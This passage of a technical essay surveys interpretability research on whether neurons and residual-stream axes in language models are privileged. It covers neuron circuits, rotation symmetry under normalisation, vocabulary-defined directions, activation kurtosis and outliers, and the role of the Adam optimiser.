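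The web addresses are a good reason to look more carefully before calling a neuron polysemantic. But chains of association like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself" could connect a great many things, so anyone who accepts them as evidence risks finding a single meaning in almost any neuron. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

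The same concern applies to the essay's statistics. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one side of a neuron's range, since neurons in such models can take large negative values as well as large positive ones. Commentators compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons he had interpreted in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable.

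According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is only about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty is about what counts as one main meaning. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper.

Even if the estimates are right, they cover only neurons. Testing whether the neuron axes are special would require judging random combinations of neurons by the same standard. If 90% of those also seemed to have one main function, the result would reflect the standard rather than the axes. A neuron with several meanings can still be special because, as De Varda and colleagues point out, it may carry more information about a given property than a random combination of neurons does.

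Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, offer a measure that relies less on a reader's judgement. They project a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary to score every token. For neurons with one coherent concept, the scores have high kurtosis, meaning a few tokens have extreme scores while most are near the middle. They look for rotations of the weights that separate a neuron's concepts, so the neuron is a starting point rather than the final unit.

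### Tracing circuits through neurons

One can test whether features line up with the neuron axes by counting how many neurons a model needs for a particular task, without interpreting each neuron. A few neurons should be enough if the parts of the computation lie along the axes, but the analyst will need many if they are spread across the layer.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with over 14,000 neurons in each layer. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the choice and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also fixed the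 circuit's neurons instead, to see whether the preference disappeared.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both checks. Arora and colleagues made the same measurements with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained dictionaries that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. They found that circuits made of neurons were just as small as circuits made of these directions. Many people had turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that neurons were too tangled to use.

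Earlier studies had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured the MLP's output, after the second matrix has returned the vector to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations just before that matrix. With the same scoring method, circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity privileges the axes of the activations but not those of the output, which would explain the difference.

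That explanation is natural, and the difference is strikingly large, but the comparison does not isolate the choice of axes because the second matrix compresses the activations into fewer coordinates as well as rotating them. Rotating the activations without compressing them would be a cleaner test.

How well neurons compare with autoencoder directions also depends on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, a common technique that estimates an effect by averaging gradients along a path between two inputs, neurons did somewhat worse. The gap closed only when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation that is accurate for the given input. The final checks used the original model in both cases, so the better result is not an artefact of the approximation. An analyst with a poor scoring method can therefore mistake a sparse computation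 for a dense one.

The neurons in a small circuit can each have more than one meaning. A neuron might be essential for verb agreement and also respond to chemistry. Arora and colleagues therefore also looked at what neurons did when the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

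They also scaled a single neuron across 50 questions of this kind, and in most of them this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. That neuron clearly has a consistent role in this task. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions, so the example doesn't show how common such neurons are. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

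Cammarata's and Arora's findings may partly reflect changes in the models. Cammarata believes bigger models learn narrower neurons. The superposition account would also predict this if the number of neurons grows faster than the number of features that need them. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs have made it easier to fit in features without losing sparsity.

### The same privilege with different alignment

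Every coordinatewise nonlinearity privileges the neuron axes, but not all of them seem to attract features to those axes. The clearest evidence comes from Saha, Bergen and Khosla's *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step, on 11 simple tasks from cognitive science. One version used softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and the other used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

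The researchers then used two tasks with no shared requirements. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for two separate parts of the hidden state, one for each task, where deleting either part would damage its own task and spare the other. The score below is higher when the damage is more selective.

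| How the hidden state is divided | Softplus | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a learned linear map that may also stretch axes | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, and deleting groups of neurons separated the tasks fairly well. In the tanh network, only 30% specialised, and deleting neurons did not separate the tasks at all. Searching for a better grouping of the tanh neurons raised the score to only 0.08. The tasks did separate after a rotation, so the tanh network kept them in largely separate subspaces that did not line up with the neuron axes.

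A learned rotation has many more adjustable parameters than a grouping of neurons, so we should expect it to do somewhat better, as it does even with softplus. That advantage cannot explain why grouping neurons works well in the softplus network and fails completely in the tanh network. One possible reason is that softplus stays close to zero over a wide range of negative inputs, so a neuron can be almost inactive during one task and active during another. A tanh neuron is near zero only where the function is almost a straight line, so the nonlinearity does little there to distinguish the axes.

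The results concern whole tasks rather than single features. Two tasks can occupy separate subspaces even if no direction within either subspace is special, so finding the right rotation would still not determine which directions are features.

Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models, where grammar and meaning occupy separable subspaces but involve overlapping sets of units. They took activations from the models' second-to-last layer, which in a transformer means the residual stream, and averaged them over all the words, whereas Arora and colleagues looked at neurons inside the MLPs. This difference may explain why Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits instead.

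## The residual stream, where rotation leaves the computation unchanged

No nonlinearity acts separately on the residual stream's coordinates, so Elhage, Nanda and colleagues concluded in 2021 that one could rotate the whole stream without changing the model's behaviour. They were right, but each layer also normalises the length of the state it reads, which limits the possible changes of axes. These limits differ between models.

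### Rotating every matrix together

A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. That vector is the first state of the residual stream. Each attention or MLP block then normalises the current state x, multiplies it by a reading matrix W_in, and carries out its own internal computation. It multiplies the result m by a writing matrix W_out and adds the product to the stream. If N(x) is the normalised state, the block receives W_in N(x) and the new state is

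x + W_out m.

After the last block, an unembedding matrix U converts the normalised state N(x) into a vector of scores, U N(x), one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Now choose any rotation R, with inverse R⁻¹, and change the weights as follows:

| Part of the network | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding vector | e | Re |
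| Reading matrix | W_in | W_in R⁻¹ |
| Writing matrix | W_out | R W_out |
| Unembedding | U | U R⁻¹ |

The stream now starts at Rx instead of x. Suppose that normalising a rotated state gives the rotated version of the normalised state, so that N(Rx) = R N(x). The first block then receives W_in R⁻¹R N(x), which is W_in N(x), exactly as before. Everything inside the block is therefore unchanged, including every neuron's activation, and the block arrives at the same m. It writes R W_out m, and the new state is

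Rx + R W_out m = R(x + W_out m).

This is the old state rotated by R. The same holds for every later block, and at the end U R⁻¹R N(x) = U N(x), so the scores are the same.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this invariance as a theorem and use it to compress language models. They rotate the stream so that its coordinates are ordered by how much activations vary along them, then delete the ones with the least variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, an open language model, while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been specially trained for.

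The rotation must be the same throughout the network, because each block adds its output to a state that earlier blocks produced, and the sum is meaningful only if both use the same axes. In *ARO*, a paper on training methods, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) checked this on a small, untrained transformer with about a million parameters. One shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, while separate random rotations for each matrix changed them considerably. The paper takes the symmetry from research on quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely).

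### Why only rotations

RMSNorm, the normalisation used in Llama and many other recent models, divides a state by the root mean square of its coordinates. The root mean square is the state's length divided by a constant, so we can ignore the constant and take N(x) to be x divided by its length. A rotation does not change lengths, so we get the same result whether we rotate or normalise first, as the derivation assumed.

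Stretching an axis does change lengths, and it changes them by different factors for different states. Here is what happens if we double the first coordinate:

| State | Normalised | Stretched state | Normalised after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 5) | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 1) |
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 4) | (0.83, 0.55) |

A later matrix that corrected for the stretch would have to leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, because of the first two rows. Only the identity matrix does that, and it cannot turn (0.83, 0.55) back into (0.6, 0.8).

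Suppose we apply an invertible matrix A to the state, and some matrix B satisfies N(Ax) = B N(x) for every x. Then Bx always points the same way as Ax, so A⁻¹B sends every vector to a multiple of itself. A linear map can do this only if it multiplies all vectors by the same number, since otherwise the sum of two vectors with different multipliers would change direction. B is therefore a multiple of A, and substituting this into the equation shows that A changes every length by the same factor. This makes A a rotation combined with a uniform scaling, and the scaling matters little because normalisation immediately removes it.

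In a stream with 768 coordinates, an arbitrary matrix has 589,824 adjustable entries, whereas a rotation has only 294,528 free parameters. Attention heads illustrate the greater freedom that would exist without normalisation. A head compares tokens by taking the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Van Nierop (2024) shows in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that applying any invertible matrix to the keys, even one that stretches them, leaves this product unchanged if the queries get a compensating change and no other operation acts on the queries or keys before the comparison.

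### Gains and mean subtraction

Most normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The gains act on each coordinate separately, but they don't privilege the axes because the matrix multiplication that follows can absorb them. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains, the block receives W_in G N(x). We can replace W_in with W_in G and set every gain to 1, and we can then rotate the stream freely.

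If we insist on keeping the gains as a separate list, most rotations are no longer possible. Suppose the gains are 1 and 3 and we turn the axes by 45 degrees. In the new axes, the same operation has the matrix

(2, −1; −1, 2),

where the semicolon separates the rows. This mixes the two coordinates, so no list of two gains can express it. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that with separate gains the only rotations left are those that reorder the coordinates and reverse the signs of some of them. An exception would arise if two coordinates had equal gains in every layer, but Sweeney found no such pair in five public models.

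Whether RMSNorm privileges the stream's axes therefore depends on what we hold fixed. The test for architectural privilege allows us to fold in the gains, so by that test the axes are not privileged. But they are privileged if we also require the network to keep its stored format, with the gains separate. That format could matter during training, which updates each gain individually, even though the trained network's function can be written without them.

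LayerNorm, an older method used in GPT-2, creates a more serious exception. It subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate before normalising the length. For the states (3, 1) and (3, 4), subtracting the averages gives (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5), and dividing by length gives (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If we first rotate the states by 90 degrees, they become (−1, 3) and (−4, 3), and LayerNorm sends both to (−0.71, 0.71), so no later matrix can recover the difference between them.

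Mean subtraction removes whatever part of the state lies along (1, 1, …, 1), the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Van Nierop therefore finds that the permitted rotations are those that leave this direction in place. LayerNorm does privilege something in the stream, but it is a single direction that points between all the axes rather than along any of them. (Van Nierop's equations also leave out the gains, so they apply to a network in which someone has already folded them in.)

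We folded the gains into the next matrix, but we cannot do the same with the subtraction, because the division by length comes before that matrix and uses the length after subtraction. Subtraction reduces the length of (3, 1) from 3.16 to 1.41 and that of (3, 4) from 5 to 0.71. The ratio differs from state to state, so a fixed matrix cannot correct for it.

Ashkboos and colleagues show that we can instead move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. If the embedding and every block write only vectors whose coordinates average zero, their sum also averages zero. LayerNorm's mean subtraction then has no effect, so we can replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The resulting network computes the same function as the original and allows any rotation of its stream. The stream still has no component along one direction, but a rotation can now change which direction that is.

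When Gong and colleagues used LayerNorm in their test network without this conversion, a shared rotation changed its predictions only very slightly. But Sweeney found that independently reversing coordinate signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a token's score by as much as 105.8. Permitted relabellings of seven other models changed scores by no more than 0.00013, about what one would expect from rounding.

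### What the rotation leaves fixed

The symmetry rotates the weights along with the activations. The inner product between a state h and the weights w that read it stays the same, since (wR⁻¹)(Rh) = wh. The symmetry therefore does not show that directions in the residual stream are arbitrary.

The state (3, 4) and weights (1, 2) from the earlier example have a dot product of 11. We now rotate the axes so that the first one passes through the state, and we also track a second direction, (2, −1).

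| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| State | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Weights | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
| Inner product of state and weights | 11 | 11 |
| Second direction | (2, −1) | (0.4, −2.2) |
| Inner product of second direction and weights | 0 | 0 |

The state has two nonzero coordinates in the original axes and only one in the rotated axes. An analyst who counted active coordinates would call it distributed in the original copy of the network and local in the rotated copy. We could rotate the axes to line up with any state, so lying on an axis of the stream means nothing by itself. But in both copies, moving along the state's direction increases the block's input, and moving along the second direction leaves it unchanged.

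A direction's relation to the weights is therefore a property of the network, while its coordinates depend on the basis chosen to store the network. Rotating the states and weights together also preserves the angles between two states, between two sets of reading weights, and between what one block writes and what another reads. It can change the size of a coordinate and the number of coordinates near zero.

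Sweeney demonstrates the difference with steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. After he relabelled a model's coordinates and transformed the vectors to match, their effects matched those of the originals to within 0.0001, although their ten largest coordinates no longer overlapped. He also relabelled a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, and a small set of weight changes from training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. When he transformed the weight changes correctly, accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 94.5% before relabelling. When he reordered their coordinates but left out the sign changes, accuracy fell to 52.3%, the same as without the training.

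Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, gives a reason to doubt that the geometry of the activations alone is enough to describe a network's representations. He damaged language models and then repaired them in two ways. The first method matched their activations to the original model's, reaching about 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure based on inner products between activations, which ignores rotations. The repaired models' perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was still hundreds or thousands of times higher than the original's. The second method matched the original's output probabilities instead, and the repaired model then agreed with the original on the most likely token 98% of the time.

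Activations can differ in geometry even with a CKA score of 0.99, because CKA gives most weight to high-variance directions. The first repair may therefore have missed low-variance directions that the later weights depend on. That would explain the failure, and it would also show why the geometry of the activations is a poor guide unless we know which directions the later weights depend on.

These fixed relations do not favour "cat" over a mixture such as cat + car, because both have definite inner products with every set of weights. The model's vocabulary is the most obvious candidate for singling out directions.

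### Directions defined by the vocabulary

The axes of a transformer's output scores can't be rotated without changing the model's output, because each axis belongs to one token, such as "is" or "are". The unembedding matrix U connects these axes to the residual stream through a row of weights for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised state, so the row is a direction in the stream, and moving the state along it tends to raise that token's score.

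For example, suppose "is" has the row (1, 2) and "are" has the row (2, −1). The normalised state (0.6, 0.8) gives "is" a score of 2.2 and "are" a score of 0.4. Adding (3, 1) to the normalised state would raise both scores by 5. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so in a model with only these two tokens the probabilities would stay the same. The choice between the words depends on the difference between the rows, (−1, 3).

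*Off-Axis, On Purpose* describes the read-out as supplying "a privileged set of directions in an otherwise arbitrary space". These directions are special because of their relation to the trained weights and, through them, to particular words. This use of "privileged" does not quite fit the architectural sense, because U can rotate with everything else and its rows point in random directions before training. It also does not depend on the distribution of activations.

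### Moving attention's values toward the read-out

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Mark Oskin of the University of Washington studied where the middle layers of a transformer place their results relative to the read-out. He trained nine 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed, and analysed the five that trained successfully. He passed each block's output through the final normalisation and the unembedding, then measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. For attention outputs, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For MLP outputs, it stayed near 85 degrees for most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees at the end.

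These angles are weak evidence on their own, since unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. They also don't justify Oskin's occasional claim that the unembedding discards what the middle layers write. A block's output can be perpendicular to the final prediction and still raise the scores of many other tokens.

His intervention is more informative. An attention head computes a value vector for each token and passes on a weighted average of them. Oskin rotated these value vectors slightly toward the read-out and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from random rotations of the same size. He left the unembedding unchanged, so the rotations could change the predictions despite the symmetry.

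| Rotation | Damage relative to a random rotation | Same comparison without averaging across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 64 times | 1.05 times |
| 20 degrees | 84 times | 1.14 times |

If all directions had the same relation to the rest of the network, the first ratio would have been close to 1. The last column helps explain why it was not. When each token kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average, rotating that value toward the read-out did hardly more harm than rotating it in a random direction. Oskin infers that the models keep attention's values away from the read-out because averaging would otherwise blend the predictions of neighbouring tokens. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, because a random rotation of that size is also very damaging.

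The choice of axes for the rest of the middle layers seemed not to matter, although the read-out directions mattered a great deal. Oskin trained further models with a fixed rotation inserted halfway through the network. He also added a training penalty that kept the first half's results perpendicular to the final prediction and the second half's results aligned with it. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, averaged 26.3%, compared with 26.6% for the ordinary models. No rotation did notably better or worse than the others. He excluded two further runs that failed to train or were stopped early.

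The algebra would predict this result for a network with RMSNorm and separate embedding and unembedding matrices, because the later layers could fully absorb the inserted rotation. The result is less predictable for Oskin's models, which use LayerNorm and share one matrix between embedding and unembedding, so both halves of the network must work with the same token directions.

He then drew a random basis before training and added a penalty for correlations between the first half's activations along its axes. Seven of eight models trained successfully, and those correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker in the chosen basis than in others. Accuracy on LAMBADA was unaffected, although perplexity rose from 19.1 to 19.5. Training can therefore give distinctive statistics to a basis chosen arbitrarily in advance.

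This freedom is compatible with the fixed relations in the two-dimensional example, because models with different middle-layer axes have different middle-layer weights that suit those axes. All of these results come from one small architecture with 125 million parameters, trained on one collection of web text. Oskin leaves open whether they hold at larger scale.

### A workspace defined by its effect on output

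The unembedding reads only the final state, but a direction in a middle layer can also affect the output through the layers that follow. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses this indirect influence to define directions. For each layer, a matrix J describes how a small change to the state would alter the final state at the current token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying by the unembedding U gives UJ, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row is a direction along which a small change would, on average, make the model more likely to output that token now or later.

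The directions given by the rows of UJ do not depend on the stored axes. In a rotated copy of the network, J becomes RJR⁻¹ and U becomes UR⁻¹, so UJ becomes UJR⁻¹. The rows rotate with the activations, so every inner product between a row and an activation stays the same.

There are more rows than dimensions, so the rows may span the whole space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity, as the set of states that can be built by adding a few rows, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, so a method that looks for the directions of greatest variance could easily miss it.

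To test whether this small part has a special role, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal vector for each concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they swapped one concept for another using one part or the other, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, the effect of swapping it fell to zero.

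This comparison is somewhat circular, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their influence on words and then measured the model's output. They acknowledge that a connection is to be expected. But the size of the gap was not guaranteed, since the remainder contained over 90% of the concept vector's variance and could have influenced the answer separately.

The results that do not involve naming the concept are more surprising. When they told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the directions for "nine" and then "seven" became prominent in successive layers, although neither word appeared in the output. They also report that when they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. They repeated the main experiments on two other Claude models, so their findings have a broader basis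 than Oskin's, though all the models come from one developer.

Oskin finds the middle layers working away from the read-out, and Gurnee and colleagues find words there. These findings can both be true because Oskin applies the unembedding directly to middle-layer outputs, whereas J includes the effect of later layers on them. A direction can be perpendicular to a word's row in U and still lead the model to output that word several layers later.

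The vocabulary also limits this method, because each direction belongs to a single token. A concept that takes several tokens to express has no direction of its own unless researchers extend the method. The model's designers chose the vocabulary before training. That vocabulary and the trained weights determine which direction promotes "orange", but a different vocabulary would have given a different set of directions.

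## Directions singled out by activation statistics

In most trained language models, activations in the residual stream are far larger on a few stored coordinates than on the rest, although the stream's rotation symmetry gives no reason to expect this. People often conclude that the stream has a privileged basis. That could be either of two independent claims: that the stored coordinates differ statistically from other axes, or that some directions differ statistically from others, whether or not they line up with a stored coordinate.

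### Kurtosis across coordinates and across inputs

Kurtosis can detect both kinds of difference, depending on which numbers we apply it to. It is the average fourth power of the numbers' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Fourth powers give extreme values a lot of weight, so a few very large numbers make the kurtosis high. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

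To test whether the stored coordinates are privileged, Elhage and colleagues compute the kurtosis across the entries of each token's activation vector and average it over many tokens. They argue that if the axes are arbitrary, each feature's direction is random relative to them. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a Gaussian, up to scale. An activation vector is a sum of such directions, and a sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis should be close to 3.

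Suppose a vector has 1,000 entries, one equal to 100 and the rest split about evenly between 1 and −1. Its kurtosis is about 825. If we rotate the axes at random, the large entry spreads over all the coordinates and the kurtosis falls to about 3. Any other vector would also end up near 3, because a random rotation turns it into a random direction. The rotated result therefore confirms that the measure works but does not show which directions the network uses.

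A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary either. Elhage and colleagues point out that features aligned with the axes would also give a kurtosis of 3 if their activations were Gaussian. Testing only for heavy tails can also miss special axes. For example, a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 1, well below the Gaussian value, even though most rotations would make its entries unequal in size.

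To test a single direction, we instead measure how far the state lies along it on many different inputs. Take a signal that is zero on 95% of inputs, a on 2.5% and −a on 2.5%. Its mean is zero, its average square is 0.05a², and its average fourth power is 0.05a⁴, so its kurtosis is

0.05a⁴ / (0.05a²)² = 1 / 0.05 = 20.

Suppose a layer contains 100 independent signals of this kind, each on its own axis. We rotate the axes so that the activation along each new axis is a sum of all 100 signals, each weighted by 0.1 or −0.1. Each signal has an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 17. When independent signals have equal variances and their squared weights add up to 1, each signal contributes its excess kurtosis times the fourth power of its weight to the excess kurtosis of the sum. The excess along a new axis is therefore 100 × 0.0001 × 17 = 0.17, and the kurtosis is 3.17.

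Someone who examined only the new axes would see nearly Gaussian activations on all of them, but activations along the original directions, which now lie between the axes, still have a kurtosis of 20.

| Activations | Kurtosis across the entries of one vector | Kurtosis along the signal's own direction, across inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse signals, each on its own axis | About 20 | 20 |
| The same signals spread evenly over the axes | A little under 3 | 20 |
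| One entry always near 100, with slight Gaussian variation, and the others near 1 or −1 | About 825 | 3 |

The network in the second row has special directions, but none of its coordinates is special. In the third row, one coordinate stands out sharply, but its value is of little use for telling inputs apart.

### Variance and rescaling

Researchers more often look for directions of high variance, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of Gaussian activations has variance 9 along (1, 1) and variance 1 along (1, −1). PCA finds (1, 1) first. If we divide the component along (1, 1) by 3, the variance becomes 1 in every direction, and PCA no longer singles out any direction.

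This rescaling is called whitening. For Gaussian data it removes every statistical difference between directions, but it does not remove the difference between sparse signals and their mixtures. The 100 signals in the previous example already have equal variances, so PCA could not find them, but measuring kurtosis could. More generally, if the activations are an invertible linear mixture of independent signals, at most one of them Gaussian, the distribution of the data determines the signals' directions up to order and scale.

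Before an ordinary linear layer, the variance in each direction is only a choice of units, because we can whiten the activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. Normalisation prevents this in the residual stream, so the direction with the most variance there is a property of the network and its inputs. However, Han's failure to repair models by matching their activations suggests that this direction need not be the most important one.

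### Outliers in a 200-million-parameter transformer

Elhage and colleagues investigated why the large values that Dettmers had reported lay on the stored axes. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. Following Dettmers, they defined an outlier as any value larger than 6 in absolute size. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each through the model and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded this threshold. A typical layer had 20 to 60, or about 2–5% of the stream. Kurtosis across the coordinates was far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

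LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of the heavy-tailed activations, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that subtracts nothing and uses a single gain for all coordinates, so it acts the same way however the axes are rotated. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

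The second suspected cause was rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a much larger one loses some of the small number's digits. Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that networks might avoid this loss by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating a trained model that used the modified normalisation. The baseline model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 nats. The rotations changed it by a tiny amount, much less than training from a different random seed did. The forward computation therefore did not depend on the stored axes, even with ordinary rounding.

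Rounding could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In the shared-rotation model, every block used the same rotation when writing to the stream and reversed it when reading. In the independent-rotations model, every read and write used its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, but their outliers differed.

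| Model | Activations in the stream | Activations just before the MLP's first matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Heavy tails | Heavy tails |
| Shared rotation | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Heavy tails, much like the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Slight tails, mainly in early layers |

Apart from rounding, the shared-rotation model is the baseline with its stream written in rotated coordinates, so its blocks receive the same inputs and its weights receive the same gradients. The outliers appeared in the axes that the blocks' weights use. If rounding in the stream had caused them, they should have appeared in the stream's axes, so this result is strong evidence against the rounding explanation.

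In the independent-rotations model, each layer's weights use their own axes, so a coordinate that one layer enlarges becomes a mixture of coordinates for the next. The outliers almost disappeared, which suggests that many layers normally each enlarge the same coordinates a little. The loss hardly changed, so the network does not need outliers on shared axes to perform well.

After ruling out the other candidate causes, Elhage and colleagues attributed the privileged basis to the Adam optimizer. They called this conclusion provisional because a mechanism they had not identified could have been responsible.

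### Why Adam depends on the stored axes

Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with consistently large ones.

On its first step, Adam has only one gradient to average, so it divides each component by its own size. A gradient of (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), which points about 27 degrees away from the original. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam turns it into (1, 0), which points along the gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes. Gradient descent would take the same step in both cases, a property called rotational equivariance.

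This dependence can affect what a model learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) study simple classifiers that can learn a curved boundary between two classes when trained with Adam. They show that even a small rotation of the data can lead Adam to a straight boundary instead, which is farther from the best possible boundary than the one gradient descent finds.

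*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a rotation also made Adam train a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 significantly worse. This doesn't contradict the unchanged loss in Elhage and colleagues' models, because the two experiments applied different rotations. The GPT-2 experiment rotated the entire list of parameters, mixing weights from unrelated parts of the network before Adam adjusted them. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream, so Adam still worked on the ordinary entries of each weight matrix.

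### Training without Adam's preferred axes

The most direct test of Adam's role is to train the same model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model. Because the losses matched, the SGD model's lack of outliers was not simply due to it having learned less.

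Despite rotational equivariance, SGD can treat coordinates differently depending on the starting point. Suppose one coordinate begins at 10 for every input and the others begin near 0. An outgoing weight's gradient is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies, so the weights on the large coordinate learn fastest, and the network will mostly use that coordinate for patterns common to all inputs. But ordinary random initialisation gives no particular coordinate this advantage on average.

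*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimiser that keeps Adam's speed but removes its bias towards the axes in which the weights are stored. OrthoAdam gives each parameter tensor its own fixed random rotation. It rotates the gradient, applies Adam's calculation in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back. Adam still normalises each coordinate separately, but along the rotated axes instead of the stored ones.

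Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with a change to attention. Softmax requires a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token is useful. It usually attends to the first token, the only one visible from every position. Kaul and colleagues' version, which they call softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator so that the weights can sum to less than 1.

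The following results are for models with about 130 million parameters, one based on GPT-2 and one on Llama 2. All used normalisation with a single gain. The numbers are ordinary kurtosis across coordinates, so 3 is the Gaussian value.

| Optimiser and attention | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
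| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam removed most of the excess on ordinary tokens, while softmax-1 mainly affected the first token. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outliers across all tokens are separate problems. In the Llama model, however, OrthoAdam made no difference until they also changed the softmax, which suggests that the two problems interact. With both changes, GPT-2 models of 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters reached a kurtosis of about 3 with no loss of accuracy.

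The gains also affected kurtosis in shorter training runs of the GPT-2 model. With softmax-1 and a single gain, kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 71 with RMSProp (a similar optimiser that lacks Adam's running average of the gradient itself), 5 with SGD plus momentum, and 3 with OrthoAdam. Kurtosis with OrthoAdam rose to 381 when Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own gain again, and was 188 with LayerNorm.

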